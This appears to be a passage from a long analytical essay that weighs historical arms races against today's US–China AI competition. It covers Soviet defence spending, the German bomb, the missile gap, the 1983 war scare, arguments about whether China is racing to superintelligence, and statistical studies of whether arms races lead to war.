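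The case for crediting Reagan with the Soviet collapse rests largely on Soviet testimony. Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Americans wanted to exhaust the Soviet Union through the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against missiles. Valentin Falin, a former ambassador, blamed an American strategy of exhaustion. These men knew the system, but officials of a fallen state may prefer to blame a foreign strategy.

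American estimates from the time do not show the Soviet attempt to match Reagan's build-up that Paine describes. According to CIA and DIA estimates in the Los Angeles Times story, Soviet military spending rose by nearly half between 1965 and 1975. Growth then slowed, and the headline figure in 1986 was 2 percent a year. Over the same period, American spending first fell and then rose sharply. The CIA put the cost of Soviet programmes in 1983 at $235 billion in American prices, compared with $204 billion for the United States, and the gap had been shrinking. Soviet leaders had taken on most of their burden before Reagan took office, while the Americans were cutting back. *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, from the CIA, found that Soviet leaders had not acted as though cost mattered much to their military decisions.

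A simple calculation suggests that the Soviet economy had serious problems besides defence spending. According to a CIA report, *USSR* (1987), Soviet output grew by over 4 percent a year from 1960 to 1975 and by a little above 2 percent a year from then until 1986. After ten years of 2 percent growth, an economy is about 18 percent smaller than it would have been at 4 percent. That loss is larger than the entire defence budget, if the CIA's estimate that defence took 15 to 17 percent of output is right. Defence may have caused some of the slowdown by taking the best engineers and materials, but it did not cause crops to rot.

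A crushing military burden does not always bring a government down. North Korea, which Paine herself mentions, has survived famine with one of the world's most militarised economies. The Soviet Union fell after Gorbachev loosened political control without creating working markets. Enterprises gained some freedom to make their own decisions but had neither real prices nor a legal system to guide them. The arms race gave Gorbachev a strong reason to attempt reform and seek agreements with Washington, but it did not force him to loosen political control before creating working markets. It is therefore reasonable to claim that American spending hastened the end of the Cold War, but the claim that it bankrupted the Soviet Union is not well supported.

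### Could the United States outspend China?

Some people infer from the Soviet case that the United States can win in AI by spending more than China can match. American companies are spending more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested around $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them, and early in 2026 they planned to invest around $650 billion that year. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Chinese companies pay less for electricity and building work, so the gap in what each side gets is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still very large.

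The large difference in spending has not produced a comparable lead, since Raschka's 93 days and Dan Wang's six to nine months are both short. A follower can read published research, train on a leader's outputs and skip the experiments that failed. This builds in a lag, as copying did for Soviet computers. But Chinese laboratories must win customers who can go elsewhere, which makes them more like Fujitsu than like a Soviet ministry. The lag might still become decisive if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a few months were worth years of ordinary progress, but that argument depends on speed, and the Soviet example offers no support for it.

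China would also be hard to exhaust. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* put the Soviet economy in 1988 at no more than 55 percent of America's, and Paine says the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced seven times as much as the Soviet Union. Kennedy notes that China's economy may already be larger than America's by some measures. China sells manufactured goods to almost every country and does not depend on selling oil. Its official defence budget is below 2 percent of output, and even outside estimates are far below Soviet levels. Kennedy judged in 2023 that China's armed forces were not depriving its industry of resources. He lists other weaknesses, including a housing bubble and youth unemployment, but American data centres do not make those worse.

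A deeper problem is that outspending a rival works best when the rival wastes its money. A missile in a silo earns nothing, so every rouble the Soviet Union spent on one was lost to the rest of the economy. Companies can use a data centre to design drugs or handle insurance claims, and its owner can rent it out. If American spending pushes China into building more data centres, China may end up richer. The Soviet comparison would fit better if both governments spent heavily on purely military AI, or if Beijing ordered its companies to build far more capacity than anyone would pay to use.

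### Could the United States exhaust itself?

Others draw the opposite lesson, that the United States is the country overspending. Four companies' $650 billion is about 2 percent of American output. Ferguson's high estimate of $9 trillion over five years comes to $1.8 trillion a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of output. That is close to the 6.7 percent that went to the Pentagon in 1986, and it would come on top of today's defence budget, but it is far below any serious estimate of the Soviet burden.

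Soviet defence spending also came out of the state's resources, whereas private investors fund most American AI and would bear the first losses if it failed. British investors lost heavily on railways in the 1840s, but the country could still use the track they had paid for. AI chips would not stay useful for as long, because they become outdated within a few years.

The short life of AI chips also makes it harder for AI to pay for itself. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips and wants a return of 10 percent a year. If the chips stay useful for five years, they must bring in about $26 billion a year after running costs. If they stay useful for only three, they must bring in about $40 billion. Nobody yet knows which lifespan is closer, because it depends on how fast newer chips arrive and how much customers will pay for work done on old ones. AI may well earn these sums, and if it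 also raises growth, the spending will strengthen the country in a way that Soviet spending on missiles did not.

The largest companies' borrowing is the main thing to watch. They at first paid for their data centres out of profits, but they now borrow more, often through separate entities. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture worth about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana, in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80 percent stake. Such arrangements spread the risk to pension funds and insurers, and make it harder for outsiders to see how much debt depends on the same few customers.

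For now, lenders can still refuse to finance AI investment, as they could have refused Japan in 1905. A government that treated AI as a national emergency might remove that limit by guaranteeing the loans. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. If Washington had agreed, the cost of a failed investment would have moved from shareholders to taxpayers, making the comparison with overstretched states much closer.

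## How a rival's lead is imagined: the German bomb, the missile gap and the Soviet war scare of 1983

Governments are most willing to pay for a crash programme when they believe a rival is ahead, but that belief is sometimes wrong. American scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one, which it never came close to doing. American intelligence agencies later forecast that the Soviet Union would have well over a hundred missile launchers in a year when it actually had four. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, searched Western capitals for signs of a nuclear attack that nobody was planning.

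### The German bomb

In the winter of 1938–39 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered, with help from the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Physicists in several countries soon saw that this might make a bomb possible, and Germany appeared to have a head start. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard prompted Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger.

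Fear of a German bomb was greatest in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before any American bomb would be ready. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work. He assumed that German scientists were as clever as his own and had reached the same conclusions. The Germans had seen the same possibilities but thought a bomb would be much harder to build. Compton's fear seems to have been sincere, but it was also an argument for the larger budget he wanted.

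Until that summer the two countries had achieved similar results, according to the historian Mark Walker. But in the winter of 1941–42 the German army's weapons office had reviewed the research, decided that it could not affect the outcome of the war, and passed it to a civilian council. Walker's book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes how the physicists, who were now in danger of being sent to the front, promoted their work. Werner Heisenberg did not promise a bomb in time for the war, but he told political leaders that the Americans were probably working on one, so Germany should carry on. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, agreed to support the research, but by 1945 the Germans still had no working reactor. Heisenberg and Compton had both pointed to the other side's programme to get money, and Heisenberg's guess about the Americans was correct.

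The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher, could follow Heisenberg's movements fairly easily, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while "definite possibilities" remained that it was wrong. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a group of congressmen in February that the country was probably in a race. By June he was talking about the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a team that followed the Allied armies, concluded from captured papers, laboratories and samples of river water that Germany had no bomb and would not have one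 soon. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the following spring.

Groves was right that a search that finds nothing doesn't prove there is nothing to find, but it should still lower the odds. Suppose an official thinks a German bomb programme is as likely as not, and that a search would detect a real one four times out of five. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a programme falls from 50 percent to about 17, and a second, independent search that finds nothing lowers it to about 4. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, and a German project on that scale would have been hard to miss. Wellerstein thinks the remaining uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

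Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the bomb project because the German danger had passed. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that he joined to stop Hitler from using such a weapon, and that in March 1944 he heard Groves say at dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home to Britain. The security chief at Los Alamos, where the bomb was being designed, produced a file accusing him of spying. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

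Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed on the Manhattan Project. Most often they said they wanted to know whether the theory would work. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. Rotblat wrote this about forty years later, as a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons, and it may be too harsh on his colleagues. But each reason he lists would have applied even without a German bomb programme. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none. Einstein said in 1947 that he would not have helped if he had known the Germans would fail, and according to Time he regretted his letter to Roosevelt.

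### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, in August 1957, a few weeks before Sputnik. A year later American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1962 at the latest. With 500, it might have been able to destroy most of America's bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts believed him.

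*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a secret CIA history that the agency released in 2011, compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established. The figures for August 1960 come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and those for September 1961 come from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

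| Date of estimate | Launchers in mid-1961: main estimate | Air Force | Launchers in mid-1963: main estimate | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (that month) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | | 91 | |

The analysts' biggest mistake was to see the Soviets still testing their first ICBM and assume that the army would soon have it in large numbers. The missile was enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller one.

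Some evidence against a missile gap appeared quite early. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, because they had carried out only 15 tests since the panel's last meeting, when it had expected 20 to 30. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any trace of them. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, which could explain why analysts had not seen the missile sites, but Parkinson and Potter say the analysts had no such explanation for the missing workers.

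On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, which ended the flights over their territory. In August an American satellite sent back the first usable film of the Soviet Union. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were likely to be and had positively identified three new complexes, all unfinished.

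The Air Force still disagreed, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. But Americans feared the missiles partly because they might encourage Khrushchev to act aggressively, so the Air Force was treating a feared effect of the missiles as evidence that the Soviet Union had many of them.

The Air Force also had something to gain, since it owned the bombers and most of the missiles that a Soviet threat would justify. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and their 1961 estimate of "a few" launchers was the most accurate. But the CIA had no missile program to fund, and its 1960 forecasts were still more than thirty times too high. Institutional interest explains the disagreement among the services much better than it explains why nearly everyone was wrong. British analysts came closer with much the same raw intelligence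 because they started from different assumptions.

The missile estimates were misleading partly because, until 1960, they described what the Soviets could build rather than what they probably would. When the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, announced that January that the estimates would now describe probable production, senators suspected a trick. Most countries could build far more weapons than they do, so comparing what a rival could build with one's own actual plans will usually show a gap.

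Politicians and Khrushchev also gained from the supposed missile gap. John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that he received a detailed intelligence briefing during the campaign, but the CIA itself was then forecasting 150 launchers, so the briefing would hardly have reassured him. According to the National Park Service, his opponent, Richard Nixon, could not rebut him without revealing what American spying had found. Khrushchev was bluffing, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes his explanation to his son: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." It adds that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union in those years.

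Kennedy's officials knew by the autumn of 1961 that there was no gap, and in October they said so publicly. They expanded the American force anyway, eventually settling on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Macmillan's textbook *The Arms Race and the Nuclear Brink* says that Kennedy increased the number of ICBMs fivefold and that the Soviet Union stepped up its own programme in response. Kennedy's expansion does not fully explain the Soviet one, because the Soviets had begun building sites for their second missile in 1959, before he took office. By mid-1964 they had more than 200 launchers, according to a later estimate published by the State Department. American analysts had badly overestimated the Soviet force of 1961, but they were right that the Soviets wanted a large one.

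### The KGB looks for a first strike

Twenty years later, Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered them to work with military intelligence to look for the signs. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, passed on the instructions and later published them with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night. They were also to report the mass slaughter of cattle, unusual contacts between the government and bankers or church leaders, and a rise in the price paid for donated blood. KGB headquarters had not realised that British blood donors are unpaid. A later version in the East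 German files lists 292 indicators.

Most of these were poor indicators because they had many other causes. Lights burn late in a ministry during a budget dispute or a strike. Gordievsky says that his colleagues in London mostly did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation. Officers might look lazy if they reported nothing, and they were unlikely to be reprimanded for reporting too much.

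The KGB also had a computer model that combined some 40,000 weighted pieces of data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a secret 1990 report, which the US government released in 2015. Soviet officials considered the country safe at 60 percent and dangerously inferior at 40. In 1984 the result was 45. The model was probably right to show the Soviet Union losing ground, since its economy was falling behind. But the percentage did not measure whether the Americans would use their advantage to attack. Whoever set the danger line at 40 percent had assumed that an advantage of that size might lead them to do so.

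The fear had some real causes. In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced plans for a missile shield. In September Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviets thought these could reach Moscow within minutes.

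From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year they tried new message formats and simulated a move through every stage of alert. Soviet officers had good reason to be suspicious of exercises, because their own army had used them to prepare the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Egypt had used one as cover for its attack on Israel in 1973. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and some loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert in response, and the exercise ended on schedule.

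### How close was it?

The advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. It praised Perroots but implied that having him on duty was lucky, since he had acted on instinct without knowing how alarmed the Soviets were.

Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on Eastern European archives. He finds that Soviet and other Warsaw Pact officers followed Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise, and that RYaN was still being built in 1983. East Germany had an agent at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack. No one has produced a Politburo record that shows its members discussing Able Archer that week.

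The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because commanders can think an exercise is probably just an exercise and still load some aircraft in case it isn't. The Israelis took a similar precaution with their tanks on the Golan Heights. There is good evidence for the air alert but only weak evidence that anybody in Moscow expected war. Much of that weaker evidence comes through Gordievsky, who saw what headquarters sent to London but not what its leaders believed. The danger in November 1983 was probably that an American counter-alert would have given the Soviets a much better reason to worry, which is a serious risk but not the same as being on the brink of war.

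In May 1984, American analysts told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and explained the Soviet alarm largely as propaganda against the Pershing missiles. The Soviet Union did have an interest in sounding frightened, but Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many people at the top of the Soviet system truly feared an American attack. The KGB kept RYaN, its program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, going until 1991, long after it had stopped being urgent.

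### Checking that there is a race

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people who work on AI. In both cases, he argues, brilliant and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and the crash programme that followed depended on their support. The enemy was not racing, so the programme mainly brought a dangerous weapon into the world sooner. He concludes that experts should make sure a race exists before they join it, be wary when told the proof is secret, and remember that a crash programme cannot succeed without them.

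Belfield relies mainly on the account of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the missile gap at RAND. Ellsberg, then in his late twenties, did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. Belfield says he has heard people who worry about AI make the same remark about their own pensions.

Some of his history needs correcting. He says Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942, whereas Walker says the army's weapons office made the decisive judgement some months earlier. Following Ellsberg, he also says American analysts established in 1961 that the Soviets had four ICBMs. The June 1961 estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, the September estimate was 10 to 25, and analysts settled on four only later. His advice to check is therefore somewhat harder to follow, because checking took four years and required a fleet of spy planes, several satellites and an informant. The episode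 also shows that a rough answer can be enough, since even a force of 25 was too small for a disarming attack.

Readers raised two objections to Belfield's argument. The first was that he was judging with hindsight. They argued that in 1942 a German bomb was possible and would have been catastrophic, so the scientists were right to go ahead. Belfield agrees that they were arguably right at the time. The second objection was that two cases in which people overrated an enemy cannot show that they usually do. Belfield answers that he wanted to tell a cautionary tale, not to find an average. He mentions cases of the opposite error, such as the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, which came years earlier than Americans expected, but they do not affect his conclusions.

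Albert Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND with Ellsberg, made the second objection more forcefully. He argued that Americans went on to underestimate how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, and did so for far longer than the three years of the missile gap. He thought the memory of the gap had encouraged this, because people had learned that estimates of Soviet strength were always too high. Wohlstetter had warned of American weakness in the 1950s and had a reputation to defend. Still, analysts embarrassed by one mistake may well overcorrect and make the opposite one.

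Belfield and the scientists of 1942 can both be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that letting a rival win unopposed would do 100 units of harm, and that a crash programme would prevent this but do 20 units of harm itself, through the money spent and the added danger. The programme is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is racing is above 20 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, a government that starts at once incurs 20 units of harm. A government that could first find out whether the rival is racing would start only three times in ten, and incur 6 units on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 14 units, as long as the rival doesn't win in the meantime. In 1942 the Allies could not find out quickly, so they were right to start, and they would also have been right to spend much more on spies.

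The same numbers can be used to decide when to stop. In the earlier example, the chance of a German programme fell to 4 percent after two searches found nothing, far below the 20 percent threshold. By 1944 the Americans had already spent much of the money, so a lower chance would have justified finishing, but the danger of living with the weapon still lay ahead. Belfield's cases are most persuasive on the decision to continue. It is hard to blame anyone for the fear of 1942, but easier to criticise officials who learned in 1944 and 1961 that the fear was groundless and carried on for new reasons.

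*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a shorter version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds a warning that governments demanding proof of a race before they act may get it too late. Some precautions, such as improving intelligence and protecting their own secrets better, are useful whether or not the rival is racing, and they do not speed up the weapon's development.

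### Is China racing to superintelligence?

People who say China is in an AI race may mean that Chinese companies are trying to sell competitive models, that the Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, or that it is making an all-out effort to build superintelligence before the United States. The evidence for the first claim is overwhelming. The second has been official policy since 2017, when the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Only the third would justify the kind of crash programme Belfield worries about.

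In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it far from clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it had that goal. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

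Chinese policy documents mostly support them. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to get AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Its main targets are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. That April, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that AI development should be oriented towards applications. But a government with a secret project would publish similar documents. China's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence, because a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to forgo them.

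The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AI as capable as people was now a certainty but only a starting point, and that the final goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's aim is artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report on such statements, but only in a footnote. These statements deserve more attention, because American superintelligence projects also began in companies rather than in government. But Wu was speaking at a sales conference for Alibaba's computing services, and the company's shares rose by about 9 percent that day.

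Chinese state media, including China Daily, which put the gap at 3 percent, are no more reliable as a guide. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles should make American readers wary of such claims. A newspaper that wants to impress readers at home, or persuade Washington that export controls have failed, has reason to make the gap look small.

Much of the other evidence fits either explanation. China is building power stations, computing centres and a chip industry of its own. It would do all this whether it was racing to superintelligence or trying to automate its factories and end its dependence on American suppliers. These projects therefore reveal about as little about China's aims as the lights in a London ministry revealed about NATO's.

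### Who says so, and what they gain

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. The model was an odd choice, because the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they were racing Germany, which was not close to building a bomb. President Trump wrote in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration cites the race as a reason to remove regulations. That August Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta would have fewer rules to follow, called for steps to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry, and compare the industry with earlier groups that had inside information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. The US Air Force of 1960 fits that description well, since it had intelligence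 on Soviet missiles and stood to gain funding if Congress believed in a missile gap.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more careful version of the case in September 2026. He argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, and that a Chinese lead would enable those projects to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never says what the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, how long it would have to last, or how a better model would turn into drones without factories, minerals and engineers. These are fair questions, because a "lead in AI" may mean a few points on a benchmark, whereas officials in 1960 could at least count launchers.

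Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from tighter controls on them. Yet Amodei uses China to argue how far American companies may slow down, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not do. Those who deny there is a race have interests too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, Chinese officials want the controls lifted, and Rendall and colleagues want the two governments to cooperate on safety. Knowing who gains is a good reason to ask for evidence but not a substitute for it, because interested parties can be right, as the army and navy were in 1961 when they wanted a low estimate of Soviet missiles.

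Judging by public evidence, the Chinese state is probably not racing to superintelligence at present. But the comparison with Belfield's cases is only partial. Germany had no substantial bomb programme in 1944, whereas Chinese laboratories have models that trail the best American ones by months. American private spending has also passed the point that Belfield feared. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of national output in its peak year, and four American companies planned to invest about five times that share in 2026. They are investing mainly because they expect customers and fear one another, and would probably continue even if everyone agreed that China was not racing.

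The Chinese position could also change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may help to change it. Useful signs of a crash programme would be ones that are unlikely without one. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing and for computing power that moves into a few closed sites. The first sign worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin. In China's case, other signs could be a sudden rush to import every H200 available or a decision to stop releasing the weights of the best models. None of this had happened by early December 2026. Anyone could test Moonshot's strongest model, unlike Khrushchev's missiles, because the company had published its weights a month earlier.

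An analyst in Beijing who applied the same tests to the United States would find more to worry about. The leading American laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves, share some discoveries with their government first, and are buying computing power as fast as they can. Official advisers have recommended that Congress start a Manhattan Project for AI. Most or all of this has an innocent commercial explanation. Innocent explanations also existed for the lit windows that KGB officers watched in London as a possible sign of war preparations.

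## Whether arms races and temporary leads cause wars

The United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other's forces for decades, but their arms race ended without a war between them. People who warn about an AI race often expect worse because they draw two claims from history. One is that arms races end in war. The other is that a state will strike while it can if its lead is brief or about to end.

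### Strachan's case against both claims

The military historian Strachan rejects both claims in his interview at the US Army War College. He says arms races "very rarely actually lead to war". France launched the armoured warship *Gloire* in 1859, Britain answered with the iron-hulled *Warrior* a year later, and the two navies competed for over forty years. The rivalry ended with the Entente of 1904, which settled colonial disputes, chiefly over Egypt and Morocco. In his view, political quarrels cause wars, and arms races are a symptom of those quarrels.

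Strachan also struggles to name a state that went to war because it had better weapons at that moment. In 1939 Stalin had the world's largest tank force, which was already becoming outdated, and he did little with it beyond invading Finland. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 is a possible exception. Strachan could have added the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union.

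Strachan's list leaves out Japan, which attacked in 1904 and 1941 because it expected the naval balance to turn against it. One of his interviewers, Brennan Deveraux, asked about such cases, where a state fights because its rival is about to gain an advantage. Strachan replied that both sides in the Cold War had valued stability, which does not answer the question for earlier periods. Another interviewer, Jacob Stoil, suggested that the 2026 war with Iran began this way, without an arms race, because the attackers expected a new capability to change the balance.

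Strachan conceded that arms races can contribute to wars elsewhere. European powers developed weapons to use against one another and then used them on weaker opponents. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery lost 48 men and killed thousands of Sudanese.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Strachan's main example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which people often blame for the First World War. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz began the German build-up with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) explains that Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He thought this fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, so Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal in world affairs.

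In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. It had ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Sandhaus notes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that it made all earlier designs obsolete and so wiped out Britain's existing advantage. Germany planned to build three large ships a year under its 1906 law and four a year under its 1908 law.

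British ministers suspected that Germany was also building faster in secret. In March 1909 they warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but it turned out to have nine. Germans feared a surprise attack by the Royal Navy. Britain ordered eight ships in a single year and raised taxes to pay for them, while the German government found it increasingly hard to raise money. When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz needed to reach his ratio.

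Britain and Germany tried to negotiate, and the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because Britain wanted to keep its lead at a lower cost and Tirpitz could block any deal that let it do so. Strachan adds that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped to use the talks to loosen Britain's ties with France and Russia.

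By 1914 Britain had largely won the naval race with Germany. Early that year Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, thought relations with Germany were calmer than they had been for a long time. British warships were visiting the German fleet at Kiel when a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, on 28 June. The resulting crisis between Austria and Serbia drew in Russia, Germany and France. Churchill kept his ships together after an exercise, but Britain did not use them to threaten Germany, whose leaders were thinking about a war on land. Britain declared war on 4 August, after Germany had invaded Belgium.

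This timing is good evidence for Strachan. If the naval race had caused the war, the war would more likely have come around 1909, when suspicion was at its worst, than after Germany had fallen behind and both governments had learned to set the matter aside. Bönker agrees that the race did not cause the decision of 1914, but he gives it more weight than Strachan does. In his view, the race left a distrust that made diplomacy harder. Germany lost it peacefully, but the loss added to German leaders' panic about their country's future as a world power. Bönker considers that panic a necessary condition for the more reckless gamble they took on land in July.

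### Counting arms races and wars

A few well-known cases cannot show how often arms races end in war, so in 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between great powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the rates at which the two sides' armaments had been growing, so the result was high only if both sides had armed quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71.

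Critics objected that most of the wars in Wallace's data came from splitting the world wars into many pairs of enemies. Because he multiplied the two states' growth rates, he could also count a build-up by one side as a race. If one state's forces grow by 20 percent and the other's by 2 percent, the product is 40, but if both grow by 6 percent it is only 36. Paul Diehl repeated the count in 1983 with a different measure and list of disputes. He found that 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race ended in war, compared with 9 of 73 without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

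Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested the competing measures of arms races on the competing lists of disputes. She found a significant link between arming and war whichever measure and list she used, and leaving out the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race ended in war (26 percent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 percent). If arms races were unrelated to war, about six of the 53 would have ended in war. A gap this large would occur by chance roughly three times in 10,000.

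Strachan is therefore right that most arms races do not end in war, and more than half of the wars in that test began without an arms race. But war was about three times as likely after an arms race, so he understates the connection.

It is harder to tell whether arming causes the extra wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Hostility could produce a spurious link if bitter enemies were more likely both to race and to fight. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 disputes are between bitter enemies, who go to war 30 percent of the time, and 400 are between milder rivals, who do so 5 percent of the time. Arming makes no difference to either group, but 40 of the bitter disputes follow an arms race and only 20 of the milder ones do. Then 13 of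 the 60 disputes with an arms race end in war (22 percent), as do 37 of the other 440 (8 percent). These percentages are close to Sample's.

Studies that start from disputes also miss cases in which no dispute broke out because both sides were well armed. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison addressed this in 2005 by studying pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that rivals in arms races were more likely to have both disputes and wars. This is evidence against the idea that arming usually keeps the peace, but the arms races may not have caused the fighting, since states may arm because they expect to fight.

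An arms race can warn a government of war whether it is a cause or a symptom, but the distinction matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. If Strachan is right that it is a symptom, an agreement to limit AI training would leave the quarrel over Taiwan as dangerous as before.

### The fear of falling behind

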